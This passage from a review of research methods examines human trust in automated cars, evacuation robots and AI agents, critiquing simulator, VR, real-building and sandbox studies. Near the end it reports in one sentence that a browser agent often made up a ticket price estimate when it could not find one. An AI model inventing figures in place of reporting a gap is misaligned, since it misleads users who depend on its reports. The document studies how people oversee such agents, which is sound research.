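When drivers received no explanation, trust fell by about half a point after the malfunction and returned to its earlier level by the next rating. The ratings just after the malfunction came from a longer questionnaire than the ratings before and after them, which may be why trust also fell by 0.11 points among drivers whose car worked. But it fell by 0.63 points among drivers in the same experiment whose car malfunctioned.

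Ebinger and colleagues found the same fall and recovery in trust in Austria, with a more frightening failure. Their car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% when this happened early in a 15-minute drive and 35% when it happened late, not a significant difference. In the early group, which had time to recover, trust began to rise within ten seconds of the second failure and returned to its earlier level. Two laboratories have now found that trust recovers quickly, though they used different failures and asked about trust in different ways.

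Kraus and colleagues regard this recovery as part of calibration, but it is not clearly reassuring. By the end of their first experiment, drivers whose car had broken down trusted it at least as much as drivers whose car had worked throughout. That looks like poor resolution, since the two cars had different records. But the faulty car had stopped safely, so drivers could reasonably have concluded that the fault did not matter much. That conclusion would be harder to justify if the car had swerved into the next lane.

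One of the best-supported findings in the field is that trust also tends to rise when nothing goes wrong. It rose in both Ulm experiments and in Munich, and many of the Iowa drivers grew more comfortable over the session. People do not seem to need much evidence to become more trusting. In a University of Twente experiment discussed further below, participants watched a simulated car approach nine difficult situations, but the researchers paused each scene before the car had dealt with it. Average trust in automated vehicles still rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale.

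The effect of take-over requests on trust is less clear. In the first Ulm experiment, an early request lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but it returned to 5.52 by the next rating. A second request at the end of the drive lowered trust in both groups, and trust had not recovered by the final questionnaire.

The Pohang study found the opposite pattern. Its 26 drivers, all students, went through four take-over requests in a fixed order: a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian stepping into the road. They rated their trust on nine statements after the practice drive and after each request. Over the first three requests, trust rose by 1.37 points in the group whose first rating was low and by 0.69 in the group whose first rating was high. It then levelled off in both groups.

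Despite the study's title, its drivers did not move from overtrust to distrust. The car gave a warning every time it needed help, so it was reasonable for drivers to trust it more over time. Part of the difference between the groups may also be regression to the mean. Some people are placed in the low group because they happened to give a low first rating, and their next rating will tend to be higher whatever the car does. The questionnaire may explain some of the disagreement with Ulm, since it includes questions about whether drivers understand the system, and understanding grows with practice.

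### What drivers hear beforehand

In the second Ulm experiment, one group of drivers learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. Their trust fell by 0.08 points after the real malfunction, compared with 0.47 among drivers who knew only that the car had a safe mode. The warning had no significant effect on trust at the start of the drive, which matters to manufacturers who worry that warning customers about malfunctions will put them off.

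The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. All participants in the first experiment had experienced a malfunction during practice without hearing the reason, and their trust still fell. But the evidence is limited. Only 12 drivers received the explanation and then had a malfunction, and Kraus and colleagues tested whether trust fell within each group, but not whether it fell more in one group than in the other. The result also comes from a single laboratory.

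Information that raises drivers' trust in automation can be dangerous. In *Introduction matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 drivers one of two introductions to the same Level 3 car. One stressed the benefits of automation, and the other reminded drivers what could go wrong. Everyone then drove on a simulated motorway for 17 minutes while doing a second task. Taking over was optional in the first and last of three situations, but in the second, drivers had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

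Drivers who heard the favourable introduction trusted the car more and looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. At the obstacle, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later. Six of these 20 drivers hit the obstacle, compared with none of the 20 in the other group. If the introductions had made no difference, all six collisions would fall in the same group only about one time in fifty. With only 20 drivers, the collision rate itself is much less certain and could be from about 12% to 54%.

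The introduction evidently changed how participants behaved, but perhaps not only by changing their trust. Participants who had just heard what could go wrong may have watched the road because they expected the researchers to stage a failure. Published accounts of the study also disagree about which group overruled the automation more often when taking over was optional, so that result is best set aside.

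*Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021) also linked trust to attention. Drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, while drivers with low trust scanned the road and controls more often. The evidence on collisions, however, comes from only one simulator.

### Taking over in time

Researchers most often measure a take-over by the time until the driver first touches the controls, which can overstate the driver's readiness. In Iowa, 20 drivers each completed two 30-minute drives with the trivia quiz. They responded to an ordinary take-over request in 4.1 seconds on average. But their eyes often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of watching the road, and their steering remained erratic for up to 30 seconds. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they seem to be back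 in control. The gaze figure is rough, because some drivers never reached the chosen level of attention and the researchers had to extrapolate. Still, an earlier simulator study they cite gave similar figures of about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

This limits what the Pohang study can show about safety. Its drivers did not react more slowly as their trust grew, and the group that started with high trust was no slower than the other. The drivers also became faster at the second task, finding and tapping a particular circle among similar ones on a tablet. The researchers suggest that well-calibrated trust lets people do other things and still take over in time. But they measured only how quickly drivers first moved the wheel or pedals, after telling them to react as fast as possible. Even on this measure, the plausible change between the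 first and fourth takeover requests ranged from 0.2 seconds faster to almost 0.5 seconds slower.

Trust also may not have made the Pohang drivers better at the tapping task. Trust and tapping speed correlated at 0.43, with a reported p-value below 0.001. That correlation among 26 people would give a much larger p-value, so the calculation probably treated each driver's four rounds as if they came from four different people. Practice alone would also make people faster at tapping circles.

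In take-over studies, questionnaires can also miss effects that appear in drivers' behaviour. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), a voice assistant in the car was right either 100% or 67% of the time. When drivers had to ask it for information, they obeyed fewer take-over requests from the less accurate version, but their questionnaire ratings of trust did not change.

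Responding quickly to alarms doesn't help drivers when the automation fails silently. In the first experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers supervised a Level 2 car on a simulated city commute. A camera tracked their eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time. The car drove faultlessly until the end of the fifth and final session, when it failed to respond to a construction barrier in its lane. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the speed sign and the barrier.

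Of the 22 drivers, 19 did not intervene before the sign, which is understandable because the failure only became apparent there. It is more worrying that eight of these 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision and that two of the 22 hit the barrier, even though a camera was tracking their eyes. However, everyone in the experiment was using the automation, so it is unknown how many would have come as close to the barrier while driving themselves.

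### Comparing drivers' trust with engineers' ratings

In most of these studies, the researcher decides what the simulated car can do and therefore knows how much trust it deserves. That is harder to know when the simulation represents a real car still in development. For *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) consulted the people building one such car. A Dutch research programme was adapting the car, a small electric Renault Twizy, to drive itself around a university campus.

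Three engineers saw nine traffic situations from above and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the finished car would handle each. Then 62 students and staff with no experience of automated vehicles went through the same situations in the Twente simulator. Each scene stopped as the car reached the difficult part, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the car would handle it.

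| Situation | Users' median | Engineers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus, pedestrian crossing, roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Junction with a crossing truck | 4 | 3 |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 |
| Cones, curve, another car, roundabout | 4 | 4 |

Users trusted the car less than the engineers did in three situations and more in two, with no significant difference in the other four. The junction is the most instructive case because many users assumed that the car's sensors would detect the truck, which was what worried the engineers. An overall trust score would not have shown this difference between the two groups.

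The comparison is only as reliable as the engineers' ratings, and the median of three ratings is just the middle one. For the roundabout, the published median and spread fit only ratings of 1, 4 and 5. One engineer therefore thought the car could not safely handle the roundabout, and another thought it would do so perfectly. Walker and colleagues still count users as well calibrated there, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knew how reliable the car would be. Their method suits an early stage of design, when it can show where users and engineers disagree, but finding out who is right requires testing the car.

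### What the simulator makes possible and what it leaves out

Körber's experiment depended on two of the simulator's advantages: every driver faced the same hazard, and crashes were safe. A difference of one second between the two groups would have been hard to interpret if some drivers had met a slow truck and others a stationary one. The six drivers who hit the obstacle were unhurt, and no ethics committee would allow the same experiment on a motorway.

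Crashes in a simulator are harmless, so drivers have less reason to be careful. Ebinger and colleagues tried to compensate with heavy rain, slight swerves towards the lane marking and a threat to withhold half of each participant's payment, although they eventually paid everyone in full. Compared with a drive in sunshine, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7, and drivers took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3. The share of time they spent looking at a video fell from 42% to 27%.

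People do respond to simulated danger, but this experiment doesn't show whether they responded to the rain, the lost wages or the swerves. The swerves are a particular problem because they suggest that the automation has become worse, which would lower trust even in someone who felt safe. Even together, rain and lost wages are also much less serious than the prospect of injury, so drivers in a simulator could be more careless than they would be on the road, or more willing to wait and see what the car does.

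A simulator session is also short compared with owning a car. Even the five drives in Munich took place within two weeks, whereas drivers in field trials have become more distracted over a month of use. Participants also know that the researchers have planned something. The Munich drivers' glances away from the road had become shorter again before the failure in the fifth session, and Nkusi and colleagues suspect that the drivers expected something unusual on the last day.

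### Real cars, hidden drivers and headsets

Some researchers get closer to real driving with a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does what the participant believes the machine is doing. The participant sits at the wheel of a car on a real road while someone out of sight drives it with a second set of controls. She experiences real motion, traffic and some risk, and researchers can study automation that nobody has built yet. Walker and colleagues cite one such study in which people found a defensive driving style more trustworthy than an aggressive one.

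The hidden driver is also the method's main weakness. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a single experimenter steered from the back seat while adaptive cruise control managed the speed, but a person cannot place a car in exactly the same position for every participant. After a couple of hours on public roads, the car suddenly swerved around a hazard, and most participants did not intervene. *Do you trust me?* interprets this as trust, though it did not use a trust questionnaire. Surprise would produce the same inaction, as would a belief that the experimenters would keep participants safe.

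For more dangerous events, researchers need a closed track. In one experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag in their lane. Some drivers hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel, and all those who crashed had reported high trust. This real-car experiment supports Körber's result, but it did not manipulate the drivers' trust, so some other trait could explain both the trust and the crashes.

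Wearing a headset in a moving car combines real driving with simulation. The participant feels the car accelerate and turn, but sees a virtual road that the computer keeps aligned with the car's movements. A virtual truck can pull out in front of her at a precise moment without endangering anyone, while a safety driver controls the real car. This provides the motion that a fixed simulator lacks, but any delay between what she feels and what she sees can cause nausea. The headset also hides her hands and the tablet unless the software draws them, which makes it awkward to study the glances between road and screen that much of this research depends on.

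## Virtual reality and the evacuation robot

Driving simulators imitate something most adults have done, but hardly anyone has followed a robot out of a burning building, so researchers who study robot guides have to invent the whole situation. Alan Wagner and his collaborators have done this with a maze on a web page, a real building with smoke in the hallway, and virtual buildings inside a headset. Much of their work is about whether people will follow a robot they have just seen fail. About half refused when they had to escape a simulated emergency in the maze, but almost everyone in the real building followed the robot.

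The maze and the building differed in many ways besides immersion, and several of those differences explain the results at least as well as the idea that people trust a robot more when the setting surrounds them.

### Two rounds in a maze

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports an experiment with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot lead the way, then had to find the exit of an office-like maze. A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad robot either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know it would.

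Robinette and colleagues had to work to find robot failures that people would notice. In pilot tests, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the right place. Others didn't realise anything was wrong when a robot repeatedly bumped into a wall. The researchers dropped these failures and kept the two described above. Participants reacted to both in almost the same way, so the figures below combine them.

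In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of $1 per round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The instructions said that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people with a bad robot about nothing, and people without a robot about 50 cents. Under Wagner's definition, a situation calls for trust only if its outcomes are ranked this way. In the second experiment, 129 people had to leave a "building" within 60 seconds to "survive." The word "EMERGENCY!" and a countdown stayed in view throughout.

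| | Cash bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in round 1 | 90 of 106 (85%) | 90 of 129 (70%) |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 25 of 30 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 42 of 60 (70%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Reported trust in round 2 after good guidance | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Reported trust in round 2 after poor guidance | 24 of 60 (40%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

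Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance in both experiments. Use of the robot fell by 30% when participants could lose a bonus and by about 50% in the simulated emergency. Robinette and colleagues saw this as a reason for caution about using money to create risk, because people who could lose a bonus kept using a robot they said they did not trust. Only about half of the participants in the bonus experiment named money as their main motive, and the rest were evenly split between saving time and having fun.

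The falls in use are hard to interpret on their own because everyone in the lower rows of the table had chosen the robot in the first round, so any change of mind counted as a fall. In the bonus experiment, five of 30 people gave up a robot that had led them straight to the exit, and three of the five said they wanted to try the maze themselves. Comparing the bad robot with the good one is fairer. Continued use was 13 percentage points lower with the bad robot in the bonus experiment and 45 points lower in the emergency. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference between the experiments, even with groups this small.

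In the bonus experiment, 20 people used a robot again after it had failed them, then reported that they had not trusted it. Wagner and colleagues later wrote that such people considered the robot better than no guidance. The published breakdown of comments suggests that curiosity was another reason, since 12 of the 20 mentioned it and only two said that the robot did better than they would have done alone. Participants could act on their curiosity at the risk of losing at most a dollar. The order of the questions may also have widened the gap between trust and use, because participants chose the robot before the second round but reported their trust after that round, when the robot had failed them again.

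The two experiments do not show that higher stakes caused the larger effect, because much else changed between them. The emergency robot had waving arms and signs that identified it as an evacuation robot, while the other was a plain wheeled machine. The emergency instructions called the maze a building and asked people to act as they would in a real emergency. Each emergency round also stopped after 60 seconds, so the wandering robot could never reach the exit in time, whereas in the bonus experiment it did get people out. Robinette and colleagues also did not assign people to the two experiments at random, since they designed the second after seeing the results of the first.

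It is also debatable whether survival was the higher stake. Participants in the emergency scenario had no money at stake and were presumably sitting safely at home. Many wrote that they had felt real pressure, and some of those who "died" in the first round were upset and vowed to survive the second. But one participant wrote, "I treated it as an emergency as instructed", and others compared the task to getting a high score in a video game. People can care a great deal about a game, and the experiment may have measured that kind of concern. The result is still useful to researchers who want participants to take a planted failure seriously, because the story gave participants a stronger reason to stop using a bad robot than a dollar did.

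### From the maze to a smoke-filled hallway

In a later screen version, the emergency came as a surprise. The robot met the participant at the entrance of a virtual office building and led the way to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route. After the participant filled in a short survey there, an emergency broke out, and the robot returned and offered to lead the way to an exit. Wagner and colleagues report that far fewer participants followed or trusted the robot if it had taken the long route than if it had gone directly.

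The same team then staged almost the same events in a real building for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer filled in a survey and read a magazine article in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit up in red, and pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway through which the volunteer had come in.

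All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

Other accounts of the work give different numbers. Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 13 of 13 people followed a robot that had not failed, and that 27 of 29 "followed or stood by" one that had. These figures fit together if the 2018 account includes some smaller exploratory sessions. Georgia Tech counted 42 volunteers in total, which is 13 plus 29. The main experiment had 13 people with a robot that had not failed and 13 with one that had, which leaves 16 for the exploratory sessions, all with a robot that failed in some way.

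In one of these sessions, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of the six participants squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. The last two are probably the two people missing from "27 of 29". If so, 25 of the 29 (86%) went where a failed robot pointed. This is still a large majority, but a count of reliance should distinguish following the robot from standing still in a smoky building.

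The samples are small, so although all 13 people who saw a failure followed the robot, the true rate could be as low as 75%. That is still well above the 52% in the simulated emergency. If people in the maze and the building were equally likely to follow a robot after seeing it fail, a difference this large would appear only about once in a thousand times.

Wagner's group has since found high rates of following in a larger sample. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), the researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during another experiment, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, alone or in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That is 101 people out of 106, so the calculation probably leaves out six. The study compared ways of guiding people and did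 not test whether they forgive a robot that has failed.

### Following a robot away from smoke

Participants in the 2016 study may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot, so the result does not prove that people will follow a broken robot anywhere. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and the robot was pointing to another way out. Even someone who had seen the robot get lost could think it wise to walk away from the smoke. They might also suppose that a machine built for emergencies had information about the fire. Gizmodo similarly suggested that participants may have thought the robot was programmed to choose the best exit.

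All 42 volunteers had a robot, so there was no comparison group that met the same smoke without one. Such a group was needed to measure how much the robot influenced people. If most of that group had also avoided the main entrance, following the robot would be weak evidence of trust. The dark room is a better test because a sensible person had little reason to go in, but only two of the six people tested there did. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

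Questionnaires did not establish whether participants trusted the robot either. When Wagner and colleagues asked them, 81% replied that following the robot meant they had trusted it. They seem to have inferred their trust from their behaviour, so their answers are not independent evidence of why they followed the robot. Many also said that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. A person who sees only one way out is not choosing whether to rely on the robot, so her behaviour does not meet the conditions for trust that Wagner's own group set out. The group acknowledges this and leaves open whether trust was involved at all.

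### Why the building gave a different answer

The virtual office is a useful comparison because its story was so close to that of the real building.

| | Maze emergency | Virtual office | Real building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Announced beforehand | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| Robot's earlier failure | Did not reach the exit in time | Long route to a meeting room | Wrong room and circling, or a breakdown |
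| How the choice arose | A question before each round | A question from the robot | A robot pointing to an exit |
| Signs of danger | Text and a countdown | A simulated emergency | Smoke and an alarm |
| After a failure | 52% chose the robot again | Large fall in following | 27 of 29 followed or stood by |

Surprise alone cannot explain the reversal, because participants in the virtual office did not expect an emergency either and were still much less likely to follow a robot that had failed. It also matters little that the robot in the building had failed at an easier task than evacuation, since the robot in the virtual office had also failed on the way to a meeting.

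Georgia Tech suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. But people in the maze were also under heavy time pressure, with a countdown in the middle of the screen, and half of them turned the robot down. A real alarm may affect people differently from a countdown. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes people in emergencies as tense, pliable and likely to react to a robot without considering its performance.

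This explanation depends on the participants having been frightened, and it is not clear that they were. Several told the researchers that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and others attributed the risk to the experiment. People followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. A participant who assumes that the university will keep her safe has little reason to consider the robot's record, and could follow it out of politeness or curiosity.

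Participants may also have thought that following the robot was their job. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them the study was also testing the robot's ability to guide. A volunteer who had heard this and seen the robot get lost could reasonably think the test was still going on when they found the robot pointing down a hallway. In the maze, by contrast, the instructions presented going alone as a normal option and included how well people did without a robot.

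How the choice arose may matter as much as any other factor. Both screen experiments asked participants whether they wanted the robot's help, which made it hard to overlook the option of refusing. Participants in the building had to think of refusing on their own while a brightly lit robot directed them. This explanation fits the reports that people did not notice the exit sign. A screen experiment could easily test it by dropping the question and letting people walk away from the robot.

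The participants also differed. Most volunteers in the building were college students, while the Mechanical Turk workers averaged 31 or 32 years old and had more varied backgrounds. Students may be more used to doing what researchers ask. People were not randomly assigned to the screen or the building, so this could explain the different results.

Finally, the robot in the building was physically present. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them by video from another room. In another experiment, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. Neither experiment involved an alarm or smoke, which suggests that people may comply with a robot in front of them even without time pressure.

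Other evidence suggests that physical presence does not always increase compliance. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked people to identify targets in a simulated military task as enemies or civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, with no detectable difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen. Because the advice was random, relying on it was overtrust in the usual sense, although participants who were unsure of what they had seen might reasonably have hoped that the robot had seen more clearly.

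The two findings are compatible if a robot's presence matters mainly when refusing it is socially awkward. It is harder to refuse an instruction from a robot standing in a doorway than from one on video, but disagreeing with a robot's opinion about a picture may feel much the same whether it is present or on video. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, results about robots giving orders may not apply to machines giving advice.

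The maze and the building differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the reversal is due to immersion. A direct test would randomly assign people to a screen, a headset or a real building, give half of each group a robot that fails, and keep the wording and the choice the same for everyone. If the effect of a failure differs between two settings by as much as it did between the maze and the building, about 20 people in each of four groups would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

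### Putting the building inside a headset

Researchers have practical reasons to simulate evacuations in virtual reality instead of staging them in real buildings. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, call physical evacuation experiments difficult and costly, and they want to vary many factors. A staged emergency also has to frighten people enough to be convincing without causing anyone to panic and get hurt, and an ethics board has to approve it. In virtual reality, researchers can place a simulated fire as close to participants as they want.

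Virtual reality is only useful for studying evacuation robots if people in a headset behave as they do in a building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by recreating an earlier physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to select only the favourable comparisons. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit although familiar ones were nearby. Participants' choice of exit, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot closely matched across the two versions.

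This is the best evidence so far that virtual reality can replace a physical building in this kind of study. But matching exit choices may be easy to get. About 95% of people followed the robot in a physical building in the 2023 experiment, so a simulation in which almost everyone follows it will match that result even if people have different reasons for following. A stricter test would use a situation that divides people, such as a robot pointing to a dark room.

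The replication also leaves the original puzzle unsolved. As described, its procedure includes no failure by the robot before the alarm, so it shows that people follow a guide in a headset much as they do in a building, but does not show that they forgive a guide's failure in a headset. It also does not show that the headset's immersion produced the match, because the replication had the same story and exits as the physical experiment, and a version on an ordinary screen might have matched just as well.

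The same researchers used the virtual data to model how people move during an evacuation. The models predicted people's paths in the real building with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. This figure presumably refers to predicting a person's next position from the previous one, since nobody could forecast an entire walk so exactly. Such models could help an engineer plan where to place a robot, but they do not explain why people follow it.

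In her Lund University doctoral thesis on fire evacuations, Arias found that visual realism was not enough for participants to interpret a virtual fire as a threat. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* lists earlier studies in which choices in virtual evacuations matched real ones in some scenarios and differed in others.

### Making it clear that people may disobey

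*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual reality experiment that addresses several weaknesses of the 2016 study. The experiment simulates a shooting on a university campus, an emergency that no one could stage in a real building with unsuspecting volunteers.

The participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory. The robot explains that they will tour possible new campus buildings and give feedback on them. She sits in a swivel chair and wears devices on her shoes that let her walk or run in the virtual world by sliding her feet. When she puts on the headset, she sees a copy of the laboratory, with the robot in the same place. The robot then directs her to an elevator in a part of the laboratory that she has not seen in reality, and the tour begins. This gradual transition is meant to make the virtual world feel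 like a continuation of the real one.

Nothing bad happens in the first building. The robot tells the participant that she can go wherever she likes, and follows her for two minutes while she explores. It also tells her that any visible exit will take her back to the elevator, and later asks her to lead the way out by an exit of her choice. The researchers included these steps to rule out the possibility that she later followed the robot because the simulation seemed to require it, or ignored a nearby exit because she thought it was scenery.

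In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Soon afterwards, the participant hears shots and screams and sees someone die, and a window shatters beside her. The robot then gives a series of bad recommendations. It suggests hiding when exits are close by, and finally tries to lead her to a distant exit near the shooter, although she has seen other people escape through nearer ones. Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by how far she follows these recommendations.

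One group of participants gets no guidance during the crisis because the robot announces that there is an emergency and that it will power down. This group shows how many people hide behind a whiteboard or run the wrong way without any advice. If 40% of people hide when the robot is inert and 60% hide when it tells them to, the advice accounts for only 20 percentage points. This comparison was not possible in the building experiment.

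The design has its own weaknesses. The consent procedure mentions possible life-threatening emergencies, so the shooting is less of a surprise than the smoke was. Repeatedly telling people that they are free may also make them more independent than they would be in an unfamiliar office. The study would then probably underestimate how readily people follow robots, which is the safer error for a researcher who wants to show that they follow too readily. Moving through the simulation from a chair takes little effort, so a distant exit may seem more acceptable than it would to someone who had to run there.

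Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the shooting seriously and behave much as people did in the earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures. They were also adding a suit that stimulates the wearer's muscles and skin through 90 electrical channels, so that a simulated injury causes real pain. The suit would give participants more to lose than the small cash bonus did in the first maze experiment. It would also exclude people who are unwilling to be hurt, who may be the most careful about following a robot they have reason to doubt.

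### What a headset adds and when a screen is enough

The main advantage of a headset in trust research may be that it records what people look at and how they move. After the 2016 experiment, the researchers had to ask people whether they had noticed the exit sign. In virtual reality, they can check whether a participant ever looked at it. Following the robot is good evidence of trust only from participants who had looked at the sign, because those who never saw it made a different decision.

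The headset can also record how close the participant stays to the robot, how much she looks around and how wide her pupils are. Holbrook and colleagues hope to use these records to learn, for example, whether arousal makes people overlook exits. With so many measurements, some will appear by chance to predict whether people follow the robot. The team therefore treats its first analyses as exploratory and plans to preregister any promising result and retest it on new participants.

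Screen-based experiments are better suited to questions that need many participants or many versions of a scenario. Wagner describes an online experiment that compared a single robot that stays with people as it guides them with a series of stationary robots that each point to the next. The experiment also varied whether a crowd ran in the opposite direction and whether the robot had made mistakes. More people followed the robot that stayed with them. Testing every combination in a real building would have taken a very long time, and an engineer choosing between the two designs mostly needs to know which works better.

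*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) also used a simulated crowd, which went one way while the robot directed people another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. This suggests that explanations are worth trying in a real robot, but it doesn't measure how much difference they would make there. In physical buildings without an opposing crowd, nearly everyone followed the robot, and nobody knows how a real crowd would change that.

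*Virtual reality check* compared people who met a service robot in reality, in a headset or on a screen, and found no evidence that the setting affected their trust. A screen is probably enough when participants face a clear choice that does not depend on their bodies, such as whether to accept a robot's offer of help. But if a study depends on what participants notice while turning round in a smoky hallway, or on how close they are willing to stand to a robot, a screen with arrow keys leaves out the behaviour the researcher wants to study.

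Wagner argues that even good simulations of evacuation need support from experiments with real robots in real buildings, because a wrong assumption could eventually put evacuees in danger. Those experiments also simulate the emergency, and participants may guess that it isn't real. Robinette and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether the virtual or the physical version is closer to how people would behave in an actual fire.

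## Sandboxed studies of AI agents

In sandboxed studies, researchers must provide an environment in which the agent can act, but they need no dome or headset. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. The studies differ considerably in how real the environment is and how much of the agent's behaviour the researchers control.

### A live model, a recording or a hidden person

With a live model, the participant types a request and a working agent carries it out. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people think aloud while using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The tasks were simple and the agents usually completed them, but participants had trouble working out what the agents could do and keeping up with their messages. Live studies show how people handle a real product, but two participants who type the same request may see the agent act differently,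 and the company behind the model may update it during the study.

A recording avoids both problems because everyone sees the same run. In two of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants judged finished runs as if they had made the requests themselves. But nobody can interrupt or redirect a recording, which rules out much of what supervisors do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result, which is the only one of the four that a recording of a finished run can test.

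The third option is a Wizard of Oz study. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher play a browser agent for 20 people. A person can make a mistake or take a risk exactly when the study needs one, and can imitate an agent that does not exist yet. But no two performances are identical, as with the hidden drivers in car studies, and a person may not make the mistakes that a model would. For example, Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, often made up an estimate when it could not find a child's ticket price, and a researcher playing the agent might not think to do that.

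Researchers can also use a working agent but decide in advance what error it will make. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that they could question and instruct as usual, but chose the defect that its first version of the code would contain. This is probably the best compromise for measuring whether people find errors, since everyone faces the same error and can investigate it in their own way.

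### What the agent can touch

A sandbox is the safest environment for studying an agent because the agent's actions have no real effects. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used an agent connected to simulated services, so participants could have it repay $12,000 of credit card debt without moving any money. Simulation also gives every participant the same bank and the same airline. However, the agent can take only the actions the researchers programmed, so it cannot run into problems they did not foresee.

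On the live web, the right answer to a task may change from day to day. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, so the answer depended on when the family would visit. A copy of the website would have kept the prices constant. Researchers can also add hostile pages to a copy, which is useful for studying how people supervise agents on deceptive websites, the subject of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025).

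Participants have the most to lose when the agent works in their own accounts, but researchers may see private messages and a mistake may do lasting harm. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) avoided these risks in *Assistant or Actor?* by giving 20 students invented documents and a test email account. Afterwards, the students tended to agree that they would be comfortable with the agent only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5), and that they would hesitate to use it with their real accounts (3.85). If the students predicted their own behavior accurately, people give an agent more freedom in a sandbox than they would in their real accounts.

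The choice between assigned and personal tasks involves a similar trade-off. An assigned task has a known answer, so the researcher can tell whether the participant found the error. But the participant may have no view on details that would matter to her in real life. Magentic-UI assumed that the family visiting the aquarium lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. In a personal task, the participant knows such details, but only she can say what the right answer is, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their minds about it as the agent worked. A researcher can get some of the benefits of both by assigning the task and letting participants fill in their own dates, budget and home town beforehand.

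### Natural and planted errors

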